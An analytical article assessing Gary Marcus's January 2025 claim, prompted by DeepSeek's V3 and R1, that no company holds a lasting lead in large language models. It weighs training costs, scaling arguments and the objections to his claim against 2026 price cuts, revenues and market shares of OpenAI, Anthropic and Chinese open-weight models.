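# Gary Marcus's January 2025 claim that the race for AI supremacy is over

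## What Marcus argued after DeepSeek-R1

In late January 2025 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus declared that the race between the United States and China for "AI supremacy" was over, at least for now, and that the United States had not won it. He was responding to two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that most Americans had ignored until that month. Marcus argued that large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it, had become so easy to copy that nobody could hold a lead in them for long. He argued that price competition would then erode the profits of the companies that make them.

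Marcus taught psychology and neural science at New York University, where he is now an emeritus professor, and he started Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He has for years been one of the best-known critics of LLMs. He published the essay on his Substack newsletter on Sunday 26 January. Fortune reprinted it the next day as *China just redefined the global AI race* (2025), and The Spectator ran it under the title *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*

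### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose LLM with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. V3 uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, a small unit of text, which greatly reduces computation. DeepSeek reported test scores comparable to those of leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

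R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and can check and revise its work along the way. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and this was the clearest sign that OpenAI still led the field.

DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The engineers started from the base version of V3 and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward r for a correct answer in the right format, and the engineers scored it as (r − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then made the above-average attempts more likely. The engineers did not show the model worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024,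 an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its chains of reasoning grew steadily longer. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added curated examples and further rounds of training to make R1.

The headlines overstated how clearly R1 equalled o1. Marcus himself called R1 competitive "though not fully adequate". In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) agreed that R1 matched o1 in reasoning but found it worse on many other measures. They also complained that DeepSeek had left out the benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek conceded that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. One reader who commented under Marcus's post asked why the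 newsletter was taking these benchmarks at face value after publishing so much about the problems with benchmarks. The question was fair, because the claim that China had caught up rested mostly on benchmark results.

### "Roughly 1/50th of the training costs"

Marcus wrote that V3 had cost only about a fiftieth as much to train as previous models. He did not say which models he meant or how much they had cost to train.

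The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, a type that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text, accounted for $5.328 million of that. DeepSeek seems to have counted the hours honestly, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's size and arrived at about 2.5 million hours.

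Fifty times V3's $5.576 million is about $279 million, and it is hard to find an earlier model that cost that much to train. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of the field, puts the training of GPT-4 at $50–100 million, or nine to eighteen times the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions. The programmer Simon Willison compared chip hours instead, and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used 11 times as many as V3. The top of the range could be higher. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. But compared with models that people could use in January 2025, a tenth or a fifteenth of the cost is a safer estimate for V3 than a fiftieth.

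A larger problem is that the $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek's engineers stated plainly that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs and data. Patel and colleagues were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and they compared the $5.576 million to one line in a product's bill of materials. Many readers also attached the figure to the wrong model. Substack's *DeepSeek unstacked* describes R1 as costing "only $5.6 million to train", but that figure is for V3, and R1 needed further training.

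V3 is still an achievement, and American labs' figures for single models also leave out most of their research. Marcus inferred from the low cost that others might catch up as well, but the cost supports a narrower conclusion. A company that already has thousands of chips and a strong research team can perhaps catch up for a few million dollars more, but a newcomer with only that much money cannot.

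### The argument of the essay

Marcus wrote that the United States and China were "quickly converging on a tie". He did not claim that China had won or even taken the lead, and he expected American companies to absorb DeepSeek's results and produce new ones of their own. As further evidence of convergence, he pointed to a still cheaper model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and to a Hong Kong lab that had made a weaker version of R1 with even less training data.

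After describing the tie, Marcus claimed that there was "almost no moat left whatsoever", and the rest of his argument depends on this. A moat is a lasting advantage that stops rivals from copying a company's product or taking its customers. He expected new technical leads to last months or even weeks. Release dates up to early 2025 fit this fairly well. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 matched it seven months later, in December. R1 came about four months after o1.

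Marcus barely explains why copying is so easy. He writes only that the moves around LLMs are now "too well understood" and that DeepSeek reportedly began by retraining Meta's open Llama model. He thought Congress should investigate how much Meta's openness had helped China. On 27 January, the technology newsletter Stratechery described another way to copy, called distillation, in which a follower sends questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers. Followers then benefit from the leader's frontier development without sharing its cost. Stratechery said it would be odd if DeepSeek had not done this. DeepSeek denies having done so deliberately in V3's pre-training, but admits that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

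Patel and colleagues explained the four months differently. They argued that training for reasoning was a new method, and that large gains come cheaply when a method is new, so a follower catches up fast. They expected matching the leader to take longer as companies learned to spend more on the method. This is probably the most important disagreement about the essay, because it concerns whether R1 showed the normal condition of the industry or only the first few months of one technique.

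Marcus turns next to the consequences, beginning with OpenAI. Two years earlier it had no close rivals and could charge more or less what it wanted. Now rivals had largely caught up and often charged less, Altman had cut prices twice within days, and revenue of around $5 billion fell far short of spending. OpenAI, Marcus wrote, "may well become the WeWork of AI", after the office-rental company whose $47 billion valuation collapsed. In a 2026 post, *China catches up*, he summarized the reasoning as "no moat => more competitors => price wars => profits are scarce". The first link is weaker than it looks, because a company whose technology anyone can copy may still keep its customers through habit, distribution or a better product. Marcus had heard that OpenAI was working on its user interface for that reason. A company that is always six months ahead may also earn a good deal from its lead.

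Marcus wrote that Nvidia could also take "a serious hit". It had grown rich selling chips to AI developers, who might now need fewer of them and might not need the best ones. For the same reasons, he doubted Stargate, the $500 billion plan for data centers that Altman and President Trump had unveiled on 21 January, the day after R1 came out. He also thought that Washington's attempt to hold China back by restricting its access to chips had backfired, because Chinese engineers had responded to the scarcity by learning to do more with less.

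Marcus thought consumers were the likely winners, since LLMs were about to get much cheaper, but he warned that a hurried and unregulated race could also bring more misinformation, privacy breaches and misuse. He argued that for the United States to regain a clear lead, some agency, company or university would have to find an idea outside LLMs, and that more chips would not be enough. He considered LLMs too opaque and too hard to debug and verify.

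### The three bets

Near the end Marcus set out where he expected things to stand in three years, which is to say in January 2028:

- Advances "will be more incremental than before and quickly matched". GPT-5 or something equally impressive would arrive eventually, from OpenAI or a rival, but whoever got there first would not stay ahead for long.
- Models would become more efficient and less expensive, while "hallucinations and reliability problems will persist". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.
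- Neither country would achieve AGI by the end of 2027. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought.

Parts of this are easy to check. Prices per token are public, so anyone can work out how the price of a given level of ability changes from year to year. "Quickly matched" can be measured as the number of months a follower takes to match the leader's abilities. Marcus wrote of months or weeks, "not years", so a two-year lead would refute him, while a nine-month lead would count in his favor, even though it might be very valuable to the company that held it.

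Other parts are much vaguer. Marcus didn't say how much progress would count as more than "incremental". A single hallucination would be enough for hallucinations to "persist", so that prediction could hardly fail without an agreed error rate and test. Of the three bets, only the one on AGI has a firm deadline, but the essay doesn't define AGI, so two people could look at the same models on 31 December 2027 and disagree about who had won. Marcus also made all three bets on the condition of "other things being equal", which would let him attribute a wrong prediction to changed circumstances.

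The bets leave out the economic half of the argument, arguably the half that mattered most to his readers. The accounts of OpenAI and its rivals can show whether price wars destroyed their profits, but Marcus gave no date for this, and "may well become" commits him to very little. He also didn't define "supremacy" or "decisive lead". The testable claims are narrower than the headline: leads should be short, prices should fall, and LLM makers should struggle to turn a profit.

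### The CHIPS Act, and second thoughts about Nvidia

Marcus confused the CHIPS Act with US export controls on chips. He wrote that the act, "designed to slow China in the AI race", might prove one of the worst backfires in history, and a few lines later he referred to "the export controls" as if they were the same policy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is mainly a subsidy law that pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Separate export controls, which the Commerce Department issued in October 2022 and tightened a year later, limit Nvidia's sales to China. To judge his claim, readers have to take "the CHIPS Act" to mean these export controls.

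Read that way, the claim has some support. The controls barred Nvidia's H100 from China but at first allowed the H800, which computes as fast but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage that traffic, which required programming below the level of Nvidia's usual software. Stratechery concluded that this effort made sense only for a company limited to H800s. Yet DeepSeek was not as short of chips as this suggests. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, and Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek also had access to about 10,000 H100s. They attributed the size of its stock to the slowness of the controls. V3 is therefore weak evidence about what strict controls would do. Marcus recommended that readers also look at a defense of the controls by the policy researcher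 Miles Brundage.

Marcus became much less alarmed about Nvidia within days. After the company's shares fell on 27 January, he posted five short points about DeepSeek. One was that the biggest threat was to OpenAI and Anthropic, because price wars would undercut their hopes of profit, whereas people would still need Nvidia's chips, if fewer of the most expensive ones. *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek* (2025), a longer version that Fortune published on 31 January, still called Nvidia's supremacy threatened and the fall in its shares sensible. This was not a reversal, since the essay had already put OpenAI first, but the essay had also suggested that Washington might have "kneecapped" Nvidia.

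Another item on Marcus's list weakens the gold-rush argument more. He noted that R1 was still expensive to run, especially when it had to "think" for longer. Running a model takes chips, as training does, and a reasoning model needs more of them for each question. Cheap training might therefore shift demand for chips from training to running models without reducing it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further in a post that Stratechery quoted on 27 January, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient.

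## How the claim follows from his view of scaling

In March 2024, ten months before R1 came out, Marcus posted a list of predictions that included thin moats and price wars. The list reflected a view he had argued for since 2022, that LLMs improve less and less as companies make them bigger and that some of their faults do not go away. If so, the leading companies should all end up at about the same level, and none can stay far ahead.

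### The limits of scaling

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI described "scaling laws", regular patterns in how much better language models predict text as they grow. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus objected that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them. He added that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably had. He thought there were already signs of this. DeepMind had found that making models bigger helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google had found that it made them more fluent but no more trustworthy.

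The alternative he prefers is neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules, logic or programs. A neural network learns from examples and does best on cases that resemble them. A rule in a program works on any input, so x + 2 gives the right answer even for numbers nobody has tried. Programmers can also read the rule, find a mistake in it and sometimes prove that it is correct. When a neural network goes wrong, engineers often can't tell why and can do little except add more data. Marcus thought that was tolerable for tagging photos but not for driving a car. One of his examples of a neurosymbolic system was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared LLMs to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System One", which is fast and reflexive, and classical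 AI to the more deliberate "System Two".

Marcus's argument about reliability has held up better than his argument about ability. In 2022 he noted that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. R1-Zero later did well in competition mathematics without any symbolic component. Programs checked its answers during training, but this was a much smaller role than the one Marcus had in mind for symbols.

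By August 2023 he was applying the same doubts to business. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* he noted that revenues were rumored to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while valuations assumed markets worth trillions. He expected programmers and copywriters to keep paying. Search looked like the most promising larger use, but he saw no reason to think anyone would solve hallucinations soon, and without a solution the bubble could burst. He also worried that the United States and China were raising tensions over an "AI war" that might have no winner for a long time. This is close to his January 2025 claim, but his reason in 2023 was that the technology would disappoint, and he wrote almost nothing about companies copying one another.

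That part came later. Marcus (2026) dates it to his next article in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. It was certainly in place by April 2024, when Meta gave away its Llama 3 model and Marcus responded with *Groupthink versus Tulips. What will historians think of 2024?* He complained that the big companies were spending billions to get "almost exactly the same results" from nearly the same data and technology, and that LLMs were therefore becoming a commodity.

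In November 2024, Marcus claimed vindication in *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*. He was responding to a podcast in which the investor Marc Andreessen said that adding chips no longer produced more intelligence, and to a report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed progress slowing. In a February 2025 Fortune column, he quoted Andreessen as saying that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". A shared ceiling would explain both the slowdown and the convergence.

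### The March 2024 predictions

On 10 March 2024, Marcus posted seven predictions for the end of that year. Around New Year he reviewed them in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* and judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. But a developer who posts as lhl graded the first four, giving two of them half marks and failing one.

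| Prediction | How it stood at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Right in spirit, too low as a count. lhl names 13, from nine companies besides OpenAI. |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right about GPT-5, wrong about the advance, because reasoning models arrived. |
| Price wars | Mostly right, except for the most capable models. |
| Very little moat for anyone | Half right. Many companies matched GPT-4, but keeping up took a great deal of capital and computing power. |
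| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right. |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Unsettled. Companies were trying AI out quickly, and ten months was too short to show what would last. |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right that profits were small, wrong about the split. Most model makers lost money, so there was little to divide. |

Marcus deserves credit for forecasting that GPT-5 would not arrive that year, when many people expected it to. But he had presented its absence as a sign that there would be no massive advance, and there was one. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 67.2%, more than double the 32.5% of a 2023 version of GPT-4.

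Prices fell sharply for abilities that many companies could offer, but a company with something new could still charge much more. By lhl's figures, which assume three tokens of input for every token of output, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its launch in 2023. At the end of 2024, GPT-4o cost $4.40 and DeepSeek's V2.5 less than $0.20. But o1-preview, the first public version of o1, cost $26.25, or 70% of GPT-4's launch price.

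Marcus's predictions about the market were more accurate than his prediction about the technology. This is awkward for him because he based the market predictions partly on the technological one.

### From diminishing returns to price wars

Marcus never numbered the steps of his argument, but his posts of 2024 contain all of them:

1. The leading companies train LLMs by similar methods on similar data.
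2. Each further increase in scale brings a smaller improvement.
3. So the leader cannot pull away from the others.
4. So their products converge.
5. So customers choose on price, and competition drives prices down to cost.

Events support the claim that AI companies use similar methods. OpenAI kept quiet about how o1 worked, but DeepSeek independently found some of the core ideas, as OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged. Secrecy evidently gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months. Companies differ much more in how many chips they own.

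"Diminishing returns" is harder to judge because the phrase has two meanings. Nobody disputes diminishing returns in the weaker sense. Scaling laws are power laws, in which error falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is computing power and b is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the remaining error, which is a smaller amount each time. The writer Gwern points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns have therefore always diminished, and that people who announce this as news must mean something stronger, namely that new models fall short of the known curve. The evidence for the stronger claim in late 2024 was suggestive but thin, consisting mostly of remarks by investors and executives and leaks about unreleased models. News reports quoted by Econlib said that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets, especially on coding questions unlike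 those in its training, and that two other leading companies were having similar trouble.

Those reports mostly concerned pre-training on more text. Reasoning models were improving quickly in the same months in a different way, which is hard to reconcile with Marcus's argument. He defined scaling in *CONFIRMED* as adding data and computing power without fundamental changes to the architecture. R1 has the same architecture as V3 and improved through further training and longer answers. If that counts as scaling, scaling had not run out. Otherwise, progress no longer depends on scaling alone, and the limits of scaling can't show that the leaders will get stuck.

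A leader could stay ahead even if diminishing returns are real. Suppose a company's score on some set of tasks rises by 20 percentage points each time it spends ten times as much. The return on each additional dollar shrinks fast, but a company with ten times its rival's budget still stays 20 points ahead. To close the gap, the rival has to spend more or find a cheaper way to get the same results.

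Copying is the cheaper way to catch up, and it works whether progress is fast or slow. The gap between leader and follower is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the follower's lag, so a small gap can mean either that progress has slowed or that the lag is short. R1 came close to o1 because DeepSeek had reproduced a large advance in about four months, which is evidence of a short lag, not of a stall. Commoditization therefore doesn't prove that scaling has failed.

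Marcus had himself distinguished gains in efficiency from gains in capability. In April 2024, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he corrected Ethan Mollick, a well-known writer on AI, who had claimed that the capabilities of LLMs double every 5 to 14 months. Marcus correctly pointed out that the study Mollick cited showed only that models need less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance. That trend makes it easier for followers to catch up, so the study supports his argument about moats, but it leaves open whether the best models are still improving.

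Convergence was fairly clear by the summer of 2024. In July Willison highlighted Drew Breunig's observation that the best models were all reaching GPT-4's level and competing on speed and price. In December Willison quoted the blogger John Gruber, who compared OpenAI to Netscape, the early web browser company. Gruber thought the revolution was real but that the technology would become a commodity layer no single company could defend.

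The last step, from similar products to prices at cost, holds in textbook conditions, where customers see no difference between products, customers can switch freely, and every seller can serve them. It often fails elsewhere. Cola has hardly improved in decades and plenty of companies can make it, yet Coca-Cola earns large profits from its brand and distribution. Slow progress might even help an established AI company, because its customers would have less reason to try a rival's new model and it could stop paying for ever-larger training runs. But if competition pushes the price of an LLM down to the cost of running it, sales won't cover any of the cost of training. That makes a price war more dangerous for AI companies than for most manufacturers, and Marcus's argument is strongest while the companies feel obliged to keep training.

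### Objections from Brundage, Mowshowitz and Amodei

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and had a public bet with Marcus about AI's abilities, thought that people were mistaking the start of a new method for its end. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025), he compared reasoning models to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which showed that an idea worked before anyone had scaled it up. He said that several companies could build a first reasoning model, but that moving quickly from o1 to o3, as OpenAI had, took many more chips. More chips also let a company run more experiments and have a model attempt a hard problem hundreds of times. Brundage questioned whether scarcity was really an advantage, since by that reasoning American companies would also benefit from losing their chips.

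Marcus quoted part of this in the January essay and called it valid, but replied that Brundage "undersells software advances and oversells hardware quantity". He said chips would still matter, although the game had changed. This is a significant concession, because if chips still matter, the company with the most of them should keep reaching each new level first. The dispute is then about how long it takes others to catch up.

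The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), argued that scaling laws still applied. In his view, DeepSeek had found a more efficient way to scale, and the same techniques with more computing power would have produced a better model. American companies could now use those techniques on far more chips. He quoted a comparison with a racetrack, where the cars bunch together as they brake for a sharp turn, then the ones with the biggest engines pull away on the straight. This is a good argument against the view that R1 proved scale no longer matters, but it is less effective against the claim about moats, and Mowshowitz himself passed on an estimate that "chasers" need only a tenth of the computing power pioneers need.

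Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument with numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold each year. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost a third or a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, which Amodei thought should halve the cost again, so an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth is $3.75 million, less than V3's reported $5.576 million. Amodei concluded that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and that what was new was a Chinese company being the first to achieve the expected reduction.

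Like Patel and colleagues, Amodei expected reasoning models to become harder to match as spending on them grew, which he said would be from around $1 million to hundreds of millions. He expected companies to put any savings into smarter models rather than cut their budgets. Amodei has an obvious interest in these conclusions, because he heads a rival to DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, and the factors of four and two are his own estimates. Marcus responded within days with a "hot take". He found the essay defensive and thought DeepSeek had Amodei "rattled", but he granted that some of its points were valid and that it had far more substance than Altman's reply.

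Yet Amodei's curve does not protect the profits of companies like his. By his figures, a follower who waits seven to ten months, which is how far behind he estimated V3 was, can train an equally good model for 32% to 45% of the leader's cost without any new ideas. In February 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if costs had been falling on schedule, American companies had probably already made similar savings and were keeping them as profit. DeepSeek was offering R1 at about a twenty-seventh of o1's price, and matching such cuts would directly reduce their margins. Lovely expected AI to become more useful and more widely used even as it became a commodity. On his argument, Marcus's price war follows even if scaling doesn't hit a wall, as long as followers keep catching up.

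## What prices, revenues and share values show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic fought the kind of price war that Marcus had predicted, and which he expected to leave little profit for anyone. Anthropic has since earned a modest operating profit in one quarter, while OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue. But both companies are far larger than when he wrote the essay, and investors value them much more highly.

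### The price war of 2026

By lhl's figures, the price of GPT-4-level ability fell roughly twentyfold a year in 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the two leading American companies began openly undercutting each other's prices.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic and expected Anthropic to make similar cuts. Both companies had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cutting Token Prices?*, 2026), which made it an awkward time to give up revenue. On 14 July Altman boasted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much as OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said he would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price". Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was ready to slash its prices.

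On 30 July OpenAI cut the prices of its smaller models, by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, and by 20% for the mid-tier Terra. The technology news site The Stack reported that Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of its own mid-tier model, Sonnet 5, by 50% in September. On 22 September the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the promotional price it was then charging for GPT-5.6. Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 5.5 performed at the level of its flagship, Fable 5.1.

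Flagship list prices fell much less. Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 had in July, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. At lhl's three-to-one mix of input and output, that is $20 per million tokens, a little over half of what GPT-4 cost at its launch more than three years earlier. But Opus 5.5 costs 60% less than Fable 5.1. If Anthropic is right that the two perform equally well, it undercut its own flagship less than four months after Fable 5 came out.

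For example, on Terra, a job that uses 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs 1 × $2 + 0.2 × $12 = $4.40.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $20.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July price | $5 / $30 | $11.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | $2 / $12 | $4.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $4.00 |

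The comparison assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. A weaker model may write longer answers or need several attempts. If Terra used five times as many tokens as Fable on some job, it would cost $22 and Fable would be cheaper. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, argued that the model with the most expensive tokens can finish a job at the lowest total cost. A company can therefore keep a high price per token for some time without overcharging anyone.

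It is also unclear how much the cuts hurt the companies that made them. OpenAI credited its September prices to better caching and cheaper inference (the running of a trained model), and Anthropic also said it was passing on savings. If prices and costs fall by the same percentage, the profit on each dollar of sales stays the same. But Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card company Ramp, told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit. He said investors who are optimistic about AI expect better models to command higher prices, but technology doesn't normally reach the market that way.

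### Customers and the Chinese alternatives

Customers have moved quickly between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter, a startup that gives developers access to many companies' models, studied about 120,000 businesses that use both companies' tools. Anthropic received three-quarters of what these businesses spent on the two companies at the start of 2026 and about half by September, according to 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenRouter said its data mostly reflect AI startups. Its service also makes switching easy, so it probably attracts customers who intend to switch.

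Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 American companies and show a steadier trend. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, by 41% to 39%, and led by nearly 44% to nearly 40% in July (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Kharazian said that OpenAI was nonetheless growing faster in the third quarter. Ramp released only percentages, so its data can't show whether companies that kept paying both suppliers were moving most of their spending from one to the other.

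Price was one reason companies switched AI suppliers. The Wall Street Journal quoted David Zhu, who runs the sales software startup Reevo, as saying his company was moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and avoid depending on one supplier. He added that his preference might change again. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in October, relayed a report that OpenAI had offered deep discounts to companies including the coding company Replit, and that the software company Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI.

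Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. This supports Marcus's view that leads are short, since Anthropic would soon lose much of its business if it stopped releasing better models, but it also shows that a short lead can be worth billions of dollars.

Chinese open-weight models also put pressure on prices. In the month to August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were Chinese. But American models still earned more money, Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

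Liu described a Los Angeles entrepreneur, Li Jianian, who runs GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on his own server. Li considers it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, against $10 for Sonnet 5. A customer like Li has little reason to pay Anthropic much more than Zhipu's price for the routine 70%, but may pay a great deal for the rest. Open models can therefore hold down the price of routine work without winning most of the market's revenue. Price changes in 2026 fit this well, because the cuts fell mainly on cheap and mid-tier models while Fable's price did not change.

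American companies also build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sacra. Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promises to keep no customer data, which addresses some of the concern about using a Chinese product. Because any host can offer the same open-weight model, no single seller can raise its price much.

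Marcus attributed the price war mostly to Chinese open-weight models, writing in October in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026) that they had "forced price wars". That explanation is probably too simple, because the June reports described OpenAI as worried about Anthropic, and Altman's posts in July were aimed at Fable. The Chinese models may have made the price war worse, but two American companies preparing to sell shares and seeking the same customers had reason enough to start one.

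### Revenue and profit

In January 2025 Marcus put OpenAI's revenue at around $5 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second is partly a projection from recent usage, but OpenAI clearly grew severalfold while rivals could match its models and charge less.

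OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. If so, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. The company expects to use $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, and has lowered the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

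Anthropic's finances look much better. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to its S-1, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

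Anthropic's third-quarter loss included about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss had little to do with prices. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to the high cost of renting computing power at short notice.

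Price cuts contributed to the lower margin. Anthropic estimated that they and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18%. But some customers would surely have bought less, and some of the cuts followed from lower costs. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use added about ten times as much revenue as the cuts and discounts took away. Opus 5.5 came out only eight days before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of September's price cuts will show up later.

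Marcus wrote in November that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter in which Anthropic "received heavy subsidies from Musk". Mowshowitz (2026), however, called Anthropic profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Each has a point. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that reflects a rise in the company's own value. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record a larger debt to those investors. This cost it no cash. But the S-1 figures imply an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, so Marcus is right that the company has had only one quarter of operating profit this year. Adjusted profit also overstates how well a company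 is doing when it pays its staff partly in stock, because shareholders bear that cost.

Whether the profits last depends largely on the cost of computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, much of it on data centers and chips, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can pay the next year's bills. After that, it needs revenue to keep growing. A price war could therefore do more damage than the $600 million suggests, even if it only slowed growth.

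Marcus predicted in March 2024 that modest profits would be split seven to ten ways. Profits have been modest or negative, but revenue is concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, 63% of which went to Anthropic. Exact shares of the whole market can't be calculated because Google's revenue from its Gemini models is unknown. But companies with similar technology have had very unequal sales, and the idea that AI models are simply a commodity doesn't explain why.

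Revenue growth doesn't prove that Anthropic has a moat, however. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, while its share of spending among OpenRouter's customers fell. A company can grow fast in a market that is growing even faster, then lose its customers when the growth ends. Better evidence would be customers staying when a rival offers an equally good model for less, but Rippling's move suggests that at least some customers leave.

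### Nvidia and the demand for chips

On 27 January 2025, the day after Marcus published his essay, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Many investors feared, as he did, that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's value later recovered and rose above $4 trillion.

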